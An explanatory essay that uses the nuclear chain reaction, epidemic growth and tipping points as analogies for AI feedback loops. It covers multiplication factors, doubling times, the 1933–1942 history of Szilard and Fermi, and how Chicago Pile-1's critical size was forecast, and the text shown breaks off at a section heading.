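# Early warning of runaway processes: what epidemics, nuclear chain reactions and tipping points suggest about AI feedback loops

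## Thresholds, growth rates and two kinds of warning

In a runaway process, events cause more events of the same kind, and their number keeps growing without any further push from outside. For example, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing neutrons that split others, or a patient with Ebola infects a relative, who infects a nurse. Such a process has a threshold. Below it, every chain of events dies out, and above it, chains can grow until something they depend on runs short. Lakes, ice sheets and other systems have a different kind of threshold. If pushed far enough, they shift from one stable state to another. Physicists, epidemiologists and ecologists have each developed ways to tell how near a threshold is or how recently it was crossed, and each field has had successes and misses.

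An AI feedback loop is a process in which AI systems improve the research, software or hardware used to make better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, starts from the extreme case that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Turing (1950) had already drawn a comparison with nuclear physics, likening a mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Turing thought most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and he asked, "Can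 a machine be made to be supercritical?" People make these comparisons partly because the loops look alike on paper, with the output of each round feeding the next, and partly because the older fields have tested methods of measurement that the study of AI lacks. The likeness is limited, though, because Good's argument depends on each machine being better than the last, and neutrons do not get better at splitting nuclei from one generation to the next.

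### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events that each event causes in the next generation. The US Department of Energy (DOE) training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* defines k for a reactor as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. A process is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1, and supercritical when k is above 1.

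Because k is an average, a reactor can lose most of its neutrons to leakage or absorption in its structure and still sustain a chain reaction, provided that each fission leads on average to one more. Chance also matters a lot when numbers are small. A single infected traveller may infect nobody even where k is 2, so a supercritical process can still die out in its first few generations.

If k stays constant, the arithmetic is that of compound interest. Starting from N₀ events, the number after n generations is

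N = N₀ × kⁿ

In a DOE example, 1,000 neutrons with k = 1.002 grow to only 1,105 after 50 generations. Over more generations, small departures from 1 become the dominant factor, as the following figures show for a process that starts with a million events.

| k | Events after 1,000 generations | Generations to halve or double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43 | 69 to halve |
| 0.999 | 368,000 | 693 to halve |
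| 1 | 1,000,000 | no change |
| 1.001 | 2.7 million | 693 to double |
| 1.01 | 21 billion | 70 to double |

The difference between k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 is two hundredths of an event per event, too small to detect by watching a handful of neutrons or patients. Yet over 1,000 generations, k = 1.01 multiplies the starting number by about 21,000, while k = 0.99 reduces it almost to zero. Some real processes are this close to the threshold. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, records that the first nuclear pile had a multiplication factor of about 1.0006 with all its neutron absorbers removed. At that value, the number of neutrons takes about 1,150 generations to double.

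### From generations to days and seconds

How long 1,150 generations last depends on the generation time, T, which is the average time from one event to the events it causes. For a disease, *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* defines it as the time between when a person is infected and when the person who infected them was infected. In an AI feedback loop, it is the time one trip around the loop takes.

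Suppose that every generation takes exactly T. After a time t the process has gone through t/T generations, so the number of events is N₀ × k^(t/T). The same expression in the usual form for steady growth is N₀ × e^(gt), where the growth rate is

g = ln(k)/T

and the doubling time, D, follows from it:

D = ln(2)/g = T × ln(2)/ln(k)

This relation is standard in epidemiology. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, uses it to convert reproduction numbers into doubling times. When k is close to 1, ln(k) is approximately k − 1, so D is roughly 0.7 × T/(k − 1). Halving the distance to the threshold therefore roughly doubles the doubling time, and at the threshold growth stops, whatever the generation time.

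The 2014 Ebola epidemic provides a test of the formula. *The Ebola epidemic is ongoing in West Africa* reports estimates by a World Health Organization (WHO) team for the period up to mid-September of that year. In Guinea, each case was causing 1.81 new ones and cases were doubling every 15.7 days. In Liberia the figures were 1.51 and 23.6 days, and in Sierra Leone 1.38 and 30.2 days. The formula gives a generation time of 13 to 14 days for all three countries, so the roughly twofold difference in doubling times comes from the different multiplication factors.

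In an atomic bomb, the generation time is about a hundred-millionth of a second, which is how long a fast neutron takes to cross a baseball-sized lump of uranium, according to *Time of Reaction*. The whole explosion takes about 80 generations, or roughly a microsecond. If a chain reaction had that generation time and Guinea's k of 1.81, the number of fissions would double more than a hundred trillion times faster than the number of Ebola cases did, although each event would cause the same number of others.

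A larger k can even go with slower growth. In *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, Dushoff and Park (2021) call the reproduction number an epidemic's strength and the growth rate its speed, and argue that researchers have relied too heavily on strength. For example, they take HIV in South Africa in the 1990s to have grown at 0.452 per year, doubling about every 18 months. Under their baseline assumptions about when infected people transmit the virus, this rate implies that each infected person infected about 3.6 others. HIV's multiplication factor was thus twice that of Ebola in Guinea, but HIV took some 36 times as long to double because much of its transmission happens years after infection.

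In practice, people usually see the growth first and have to infer k from it, which requires knowing the generation time. Suppose case counts double every three days, the early pace that Dushoff and Park assume for COVID-19. If a generation lasts three days, k is 2, and halving transmission will bring the outbreak down to the threshold. If a generation lasts six days, the same case counts imply that k is 4, and transmission has to fall by three quarters.

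The formula treats all generations as equally long, although their lengths vary. Some patients infect others within days and some after weeks, and the early transmissions start compounding sooner. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general relation, in which the growth rate depends on the whole distribution of generation times. For an Ebola-like infection with k = 1.5 and a mean generation time of 16.2 days, the simple formula gives a growth rate of 0.0250 per day and a doubling time of about 28 days. Dushoff and Park, who allow for the spread, get 0.0267 per day, which gives a doubling time of about 26 days. The error is tolerable for most purposes and disappears at the threshold, because k = 1 is equivalent to g = 0 however much generation times vary.

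### Four processes that people often confuse

*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time is also constant. Money in a savings account with a fixed interest rate grows this way, without crossing any threshold. The point where the curve seems to turn sharply upward depends only on the scale of the graph.

*Growth faster than exponential* means that the percentage growth rate itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks. A debt grows this way if the lender raises the interest rate every time the borrower owes more. At 10% a month the debt doubles in a little over seven months, at 20% in under four, and at 30% in under three. In the standard model of AI progress, a single number, the feedback exponent, determines whether growth keeps accelerating like this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth need not reach infinity by a definite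 date. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

*Crossing a multiplication threshold* means that k rises from below 1 to above 1. This can happen, for example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. At a low volume setting, each sound comes back to the microphone weaker than before and fades. If someone turns the volume up a little further, the sound comes back stronger and the hall fills with a howl, even though the knob moved smoothly and the microphone didn't change. In a reactor, increasing the size can have the same effect as turning up the volume, since a larger pile generally loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. Growth above the threshold is exponential, but it is slow if k is only just above 1, so even a very important threshold can be crossed without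 any dramatic visible change.

*Tipping between two steady states* does not involve endless growth. As people load a canoe higher, it rights itself more slowly each time it rocks, until one more bag or a small wave turns it over. It then floats stably upside down, and removing the last bag will not right it. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same slowing with a ball in a well that gets shallower as conditions worsen, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge. The paper distinguishes three ways for a system to tip. A slowly changing condition may pass the value at which the old state stops being stable, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. A chance shock may push the system out of a state that is still stable. Or conditions may change too fast for the system to keep up with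 its shifting stable state.

These categories overlap somewhat. The epidemic threshold at R = 1 is also a bifurcation in the mathematical sense, because the disease-free state becomes unstable there. But the transition is smooth, unlike that of the canoe, which has no stable position between upright and capsized. Just above R = 1, a disease that persists does so at a low level, and a small reduction in R will eliminate it again.

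### Warning before the threshold and detection after it

People use "early warning" to mean two different things. Advance warning is a sign that appears before the process crosses the threshold, while prompt detection means noticing the crossing soon after it happens.

Advance warning requires something measurable before the threshold is crossed. In a multiplying process, this is k itself. An engineer who finds k at 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.98 as a pile gets bigger can predict roughly when k will reach 1. For a system that may tip, the most common candidate is critical slowing down, in which the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, as the loaded canoe does. Both methods depend on a gradual approach to the threshold. A new virus that arrives in a city with k already at 2 was never below the threshold there, so the city's earlier health records contain no sign of it. Dakos and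 colleagues also don't expect much advance warning when a chance shock tips a system, and they point out that the signs of slowing down appear before smooth transitions as well as abrupt ones.

Prompt detection requires less theory than advance warning, because growth is visible in the counts. Its value depends on how the doubling time compares with the time people need to notice, decide and act. If that takes 30 days, the number of new cases will have risen nearly fourfold at the pace of Ebola in Guinea, which is bad, but the same kind of response could still work. With a doubling time of three days, it will have risen about a thousandfold. A nuclear bomb explodes too quickly for anyone to respond, so any useful knowledge has to come beforehand.

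People can control the chain reaction in a reactor, unlike the one in a bomb, because a small share of the reactor's neutrons are delayed. These emerge seconds to minutes after the fission and greatly lengthen the average generation time. A neutron in a reactor may live for as little as a ten-millionth of a second, according to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so ten million generations can pass in one second. If every neutron appeared at once, a k of just 1.000001 would multiply the reactor's power about 22,000 times in that second.

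A process only slightly above its threshold grows slowly. This leaves more time to act, but the growth is also harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the data, so some of the extra time is spent confirming it. When growth is faster than exponential, doubling times shorten, and a response that fit easily within the first doubling may take longer than an entire later one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the feedback, measurements over a finite period cannot, even in principle, confirm or rule out that such a curve is heading for infinity. This limits forecasts of where the curve will end, but a good series of measurements can still show whether the doubling time has shortened over the past year.

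## How physicists came to believe in the nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

Physicists took nine years to get from the first clear idea of a neutron chain reaction to a working one. For the first five years, they knew of no material in which it could happen. In 1939 they found a candidate, uranium, and the question became how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, which they could measure in a laboratory.

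### An idea without a material

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get useful energy from atoms was talking "moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version in which he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal". With that limit, he was right. The year before, two of his Cambridge colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If accelerating each proton took a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

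Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. As he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), he was crossing a street when it occurred to him that an element might emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A large enough mass of that element could then sustain a chain reaction. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and a reaction that makes its own neutrons needs no accelerator. Szilard was, in effect, looking for an element in which k could exceed 1.

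The date of this idea is uncertain. In a draft memoir, *England 1933*, Szilard dated it only to "the Fall of 1933". Badash and colleagues say that Szilard visited Rutherford and proposed a chain of protons and alpha particles, and they suggest that his cool reception may have turned him towards neutrons.

From March 1934 Szilard filed patent applications on the chain reaction, including the idea of a critical size. He assigned the resulting patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He still didn't know which element would sustain the reaction. His first choice was beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that it could break up and release energy. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. He then wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

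The patent, which became public in 1949, shows how little Szilard had to support his idea. In its main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a neutron of double mass, a particle nobody had observed, and releases an ordinary neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and releases another neutron of double mass. Each reaction passes on one particle, so k would be at most 1, and any loss of particles would bring it below 1. The patent also mentions a reaction in which beryllium turns one neutron into two, but this consumes energy. An application from March 1934 came closer, naming uranium and thorium as elements that might break apart. But Szilard chose them because they were radioactive, and most radioactive elements cannot sustain a chain reaction.

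Other physicists saw the same possibility. Badash and colleagues quote the Soviet theorist Lev Landau, who said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". But Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using their energy seemed. Both views were reasonable in the mid-1930s, because physicists knew of no law that ruled out a neutron chain reaction but had not found an element that could support one.

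Uranium nuclei were already splitting in several laboratories. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934 and had found new kinds of radioactivity, which they and others attributed to elements heavier than uranium. Much of it actually came from fragments of split nuclei. By 1938 chemists had tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of this radioactivity and had attributed ten of them to these heavier elements. According to Badash and colleagues, scientists were not prepared to believe that an atom could break off large pieces.

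In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. On 21 December, before he had heard any of this, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. He had given up the search after his latest candidate, indium, failed. On 26 January he cabled to cancel the withdrawal.

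### The "remote possibility"

Fission gave Szilard the element he needed, uranium, but nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released neutrons. He argued that it must, because the fragments of a uranium nucleus contain too many neutrons for their charge. Frisch thought a chain reaction was impossible, because otherwise uranium deposits could not have survived. Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, also thought of a chain reaction but, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), judged it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain one.

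Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that the subject ought to be kept secret. By Szilard's account, Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. "Well, 10 per cent," said Fermi. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

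The only source for this conversation is one participant's memory, recorded some twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact. Szilard thought it showed a disagreement between him and Fermi that lasted from then on. Both wanted to be conservative, he said, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

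Fermi and Szilard meant different things by "conservative." Fermi was following the usual scientific rule about belief, which is to claim no more than one has shown. Szilard's rule was about how to act when one mistake would be much worse than the other. A person can follow both rules. If a danger has a 10% chance of being real, a precaution is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than ten times the harm it would do. Fermi could have accepted this and still opposed secrecy, because he thought open publication was basic to science and doubted that this kind of secret could be kept.

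### Counting the neutrons

The measurement that turned speculation into a quantitative question was the average number of neutrons released per fission, which physicists write as ν (the Greek letter nu). The multiplication factor is

k = ν × p

where p is the share of those neutrons that go on to cause another fission. The rest escape, or enter nuclei that absorb them without splitting. Since p cannot be more than 1, a ν below 1 would have ruled out a chain reaction in any amount of uranium. If ν was 2, more than half the neutrons had to cause further fissions for the reaction to grow. Once physicists had a figure for ν, they could calculate how many neutrons they could afford to lose.

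Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and joined Walter Zinn, who had a suitable detector at Columbia. They did the experiment on 3 March 1939. They had to distinguish the neutrons released by fission from the neutrons used to cause it. In *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, Szilard and Zinn (1939) explained that they used a source whose neutrons they could slow down with paraffin wax, and a detector that responded only to fast neutrons. The detector registered about 50 pulses a minute when slow neutrons reached 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide. The count fell to 5 when they shielded the uranium with a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons. The other 45 pulses a minute had to come from fast neutrons emitted by the uranium.

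To calculate ν, they also needed the number of fissions. A second detector, lined with uranium oxide, recorded about 45 fissions a minute. Only fragments from a thin surface layer weighing 0.13 grams could reach the gas inside, so the full 2.3 kilograms would produce about 800,000 fissions a minute. After allowing for the small share of neutrons that their first detector could catch, they estimated "about two" neutrons per fission. They called this a rough estimate and treated only the order of magnitude, one neutron per fission, as established. This did not settle whether ν was above the threshold, because numbers of that order lie on both sides of it.

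Fermi's group got a consistent result with a different method, using Szilard's neutron source. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski also found the neutrons, and in April they estimated about 3.5 per fission. The correct value is about 2.5. With the Paris figure, 29% of neutrons had to cause another fission to reach the threshold, compared with 50% with the Columbia estimate and 40% with the correct value. British physicists who read the Paris paper put the chance of a power source at about even and the chance of a bomb far lower. Informed opinion of the odds had risen from Fermi's 10% to about 50% in less than three months.

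Physicists now knew ν, but k was still uncertain. That spring Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that such a mixture would sustain a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. Szilard then turned to graphite, a form of carbon, to slow the neutrons.

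### Why the secret did not keep

Szilard wanted physicists in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results from Germany. He wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939, saying that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

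The Columbia physicists had just sent in their own papers and, at Szilard's urging, asked the journal to hold them. When Fermi heard about the French paper, he wanted to publish everything. Szilard replied that the crucial number, ν, was still unpublished. His friends persuaded the editor of the main American physics journal, a rival group in Washington, two leading British physicists and Bohr to back the delay, and on 31 March they cabled Paris.

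The French refused, for several reasons that Weart describes. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. And they had read an American news story suggesting that the secret was already out. The story concerned only the much rarer delayed neutrons, but they cited it in their first reply as the reason the proposal came "too late".

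The head of the Columbia department, George Pegram, then decided to publish as well. He had heard from Rabi that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, and took this as proof that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

The French value for ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, appeared on 22 April. Within a week, two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and officials in Berlin had held a conference on uranium. Weart thinks the attempt at secrecy nearly succeeded and that its failure was disastrous. The second judgement is harder to support, because the Germans had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves. French silence might have delayed them by only some months.

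A year later, physicists did keep a narrower finding secret. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a promising material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, but agreed when Pegram asked him to. German physicists mismeasured carbon's absorption and abandoned it for heavy water, but never got enough of it. The war persuaded people who had resisted Szilard's arguments for secrecy, and by that summer, with France falling, American journals were sending papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before publication.

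### The first 6,000 dollars

Szilard wrote in a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that after seeing the neutrons he expected no difficulty in finding money, but was "quite mistaken". Fermi briefed the US Navy in March 1939, with little result. In July, graphite looked very promising in Szilard's calculations. A large experiment would have needed perhaps 50 tons of it and 5 tons of uranium, at a cost of around $35,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. The Army and Navy refused to pay, and in October Union Carbide would not even lend $2,000 worth of graphite.

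By then Szilard had drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. It was dated 2 August 1939 and reached the president on 11 October. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met ten days later. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he told the meeting that he needed about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all. The Army's representative, a colonel, objected that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The physicist Eugene Wigner answered politely that in that case perhaps the Army's budget could be cut, and the colonel gave way.

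The $6,000 arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States had done an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and then. Officials were only partly to blame. Fermi had spent the summer of 1939 on cosmic rays and saw no reason to hurry until the graphite came. Early in 1940 both men read a paper by Joliot's group on uranium in water. Fermi told Szilard he had not thought much of it, but Szilard had calculated from it that the mixture came very close to the threshold for a chain reaction and that replacing the water with graphite would be enough to cross it.

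Doubts about a bomb were reasonable at this stage. Physicists still thought one would need tons of uranium, and Bohr had said that separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 would take the efforts of an entire country. But whether a reactor could work was a separate question. The most important missing measurement would have cost a few thousand dollars, and the government could have paid for it without believing a bomb was feasible.

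The case for a bomb grew stronger in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Britain that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough to make one. American money remained scarce until November, when Columbia received a $40,000 contract. Byers (2002) relates in *Fermi and Szilard* that as late as the spring of 1941, a visitor found that Fermi had no interest in bombs and wanted only to know whether a reactor would work. Fermi's group showed that it would on 2 December 1942, when its pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

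### The story in arguments about AI

Writers who warn about AI often tell this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws two lessons from it: people can sometimes recognise before everyone else that a technology is possible and that drastic change is coming, and first intuitions are a poor guide to such changes, even for experts as good as Fermi. The essay rejects the idea that every remote possibility of death deserves attention, and points out that 10% is not remote.

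The essay moves straight from the street corner in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!", as if Szilard had taken his new idea to Rabi and Fermi at once. The two events were more than five years apart, and fission was discovered in between. The gap matters because in 1933 nobody could name an element in which the reaction would work, whereas by 1939 Fermi's doubt was about one particular property of uranium. The essay also suggests that Fermi may have dismissed the idea without a physical argument, simply because it felt crazy to him. According to Weart, though, Fermi thought fission probably released too few neutrons, and he was setting up an experiment to test this.

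The outcome counts somewhat against Fermi's estimate of 10%, but it doesn't show that the estimate was foolish, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If Szilard would have said 50%, the outcome favours his judgement over Fermi's by five to one, though this is evidence from only one case.

The patent weakens the first moral. Before fission was discovered, Szilard had the right general idea but applied it to reactions that could not work, and the physicists who turned him away in 1934 were right about those reactions. Many of them would probably have turned away a better proposal too, because they doubted that anyone could ever get useful energy from nuclei. Starting early did help him later. In 1934 he found that radium's gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium, which gave him the source he needed in 1939 to count the neutrons from uranium. He had also spent years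 thinking about what to measure, so he could begin within weeks of learning about fission.

Szilard's story is also subject to a selection effect, because people remember him for having been right. Badash and colleagues document four decades of other predictions about atomic energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. In 1922 Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic masses underlay much of this speculation, suggested that a runaway reaction could detonate all the water on earth, though he thought it too unlikely to take seriously. In 1933 a Berlin physicist hoped to smash atoms with lightning captured on a Swiss mountain. The optimists were mostly counting on better versions of known processes, and none of them predicted fission. Szilard himself backed beryllium and then indium before he turned to uranium.

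To judge how much weight to give a lone warning, we would need to count the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that proved right, and nobody has kept a full list. The record of sceptics' dismissals has the same problem. Rutherford's "moonshine" is famous because physicists achieved a chain reaction nine years later, while correct dismissals of schemes like the one with the lightning are mostly forgotten.

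## Measuring the distance to the threshold in Chicago Pile-1

In early 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. When he started one on 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, he was certain it would work. He said so in a speech ten years later, which Université Paris-Saclay describes in an article on Chicago Pile-1. His team had spent the previous two weeks building the pile layer by layer, regularly measuring how far it was from the threshold.

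### How a pile amplifies neutrons below its threshold

Even below its threshold, a pile amplifies neutrons that come from a steady source. Suppose the source adds one neutron. On average that neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Counting the original, the total is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the terms shrink and the total is finite. Multiplying the series by k gives k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So M − kM = 1, and therefore

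M = 1/(1 − k)

Suppose the source adds S neutrons in every generation. The pile then contains S new neutrons, kS descended from those added one generation earlier, k²S from those added two generations earlier, and so on. The total settles at S × M. Physicists call this amplification subcritical multiplication. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 when k is 0.6 and 71,400 when k is 0.986.

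The neutron count therefore carries information about k well before the threshold. It is awkward to forecast from, though, because it climbs towards infinity and no particular count marks the threshold. The reciprocal is much easier to use:

1/M = 1 − k

The quantity 1/M equals 1 − k, which is the distance to the threshold. When k goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, M goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, while 1/M falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. It reaches zero when k is 1. Someone who plots 1/M against the size of a pile can therefore extend the line to zero and read off the critical size.

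The strength of the source is often unknown, but this does not matter much. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* gives the usual solution, which is to divide a reference count, taken at the start, by the current count. This changes the scale of the plot but not the point where it reaches zero. The method assumes that the source stays constant and that the detector always catches the same share of the neutrons, and neither assumption was quite true in Chicago.

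### Testing the materials on a small scale

Before building a large pile, Fermi needed to know whether a given arrangement of uranium and graphite could sustain a reaction if it were made large enough. An infinitely large pile would lose no neutrons through its surface, so its k is the highest that the arrangement can reach. Fermi found a way to measure this k in a column only a few metres high, and he called the method an exponential experiment.

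His group put a neutron source near the base of the column and measured the neutron intensity at several heights. The intensity fell exponentially with height, because neutrons leaked out of the sides. It fell more slowly if the uranium produced more neutrons than the materials absorbed. For k close to 1, the relation is

k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the width of the column and b is the height over which the intensity falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. L, the migration length, measures how far a neutron typically gets before a nucleus absorbs it.

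*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report that stayed secret until 1951, gives the figures for several of these columns. For column 18, a was 257 cm and L² was 712 cm². If k had been exactly 1, the intensity would have fallen by a factor of e every 57.8 cm. The team measured 62.7 cm, about five centimetres more, which gives a k of 1.032. This difference was the evidence that a big enough pile of these materials would work.

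Herbert Anderson reports in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) that the first large column, built at Columbia in September 1941, gave a k of 0.87. At that value, even an infinite pile could not sustain a reaction. Esposito and Pisanti (2008), in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*, attribute the shortfall mainly to impurities in the graphite. Purer graphite and then purer uranium oxide raised k to 1.04 by August 1942, and uranium metal later gave 1.07. The Americans built about thirty test piles before the full-sized one. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counts some twenty German piles from the war years, none of which sustained a reaction.

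With k at 1.04, a pile can sustain a chain reaction only if it loses no more than about one neutron in 26 through its surface, which is why Chicago Pile-1 had to be so large.

### Forecasting the critical layer

Construction began on 16 November 1942. Workers stacked graphite bricks in layers about four inches thick, with lumps of uranium or uranium oxide in every second layer and the best materials near the centre. The planned sphere was 26 feet across and would have taken about 75 layers. Air absorbs some neutrons, so the team built the pile inside a square balloon to let them pump the air out if the pile fell short of the threshold, but they never had to.

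The pile needed no separate neutron source, because a few uranium nuclei are always splitting spontaneously. Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A, in counts per minute. Some of the results Fermi reported are below, where R is the pile's effective radius in centimetres.

| Layers completed | Activity A | R²/A |
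|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The simplest forecast extrapolates 1/A, which fell from 0.0238 at layer 15 to 0.0068 at layer 25, or about 0.0017 per layer. At that rate it would reach zero after four more layers, and the pile would become critical near layer 29. But the activity A at layer 29 was only 221, and the pile needed nearly 29 more layers to reach the threshold.

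The forecast failed because the count was rising for a second reason. As the pile grew, it contained more uranium to emit neutrons, and its centre was further from the surface through which they escaped. Neutrons wander at random, and a random walk takes about four times as many steps to get twice as far. A sphere of material that replaced every neutron it absorbed with exactly one new neutron could not become critical at any finite size, because some neutrons would always leak out. But if its radius doubled, each chain of neutrons would last about four times as long, and the count at the centre would quadruple.

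Fermi allowed for this by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by the activity, A. The unfinished pile was a sphere with its top missing, so he calculated the effective radius from a flattened ellipsoid of about the same shape. Between layers 15 and 25, R² grew 2.4-fold and A grew 3.5-fold, so most of the increase in activity came from size alone. If the materials had produced only as many neutrons as they absorbed, R²/A would have stayed constant. Instead it fell by 12 per layer, reaching 270 at layer 25. At that rate it would reach zero between layers 47 and 48.

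Repeating both calculations with later pairs of measurements shows how the forecasts improved.

| Layers used for the straight line | Critical layer from 1/A | Critical layer from R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| 25 and 36 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| 36 and 47 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| 47 and 51 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| 51 and 54 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

The true value was about 56. Correcting for size made a very large difference early on and almost none at the end, when three more layers raised R² by only 7% but nearly tripled the activity.

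Every forecast in the table put the threshold too early. Even the corrected curve flattened as the pile grew, probably because the later layers were smaller, used poorer materials and lay further from the centre, so each added less to k. An early forecast was the safer error, since builders who trusted it would have become careful too soon. If the curve had steepened, extending it in a straight line would have put the threshold too late.

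The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a commemorative history, says Fermi predicted the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days in advance. That seems generous. Even a straight line through the results for layers 36 and 47 misses the critical point by three layers. Fermi may well have done better, since he could see the curve bending and knew which materials were coming, but most of the precision came from the last few measurements. The method has held up well. Physicists at France's atomic energy commission (CEA) reproduced the curve fairly closely in a computer model, described in *Simulation of the CP-1 model* (2023). Reactor operators now customarily approach the threshold in the same way.

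The finished pile also provided a check on the small columns. From its critical size, Fermi concluded that they had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. His averages imply that the columns would have given a critical radius of about 367 cm, when it was really 355 cm. Each layer near the top added about 4 cm to the effective radius, so the pile would have become critical about three layers earlier than the columns predicted. Anderson recalled in an interview for the Voices of the Manhattan Project archive that his crew usually added four or five layers a night. A team that relied on the columns alone, with nothing in the pile to absorb neutrons, could have crossed the threshold unexpectedly in the middle of a shift.

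According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The error in k explains only a small part of that gap. Much of the rest was deliberate margin, and a late delivery of good uranium metal also contributed.

### The precautions and the start-up

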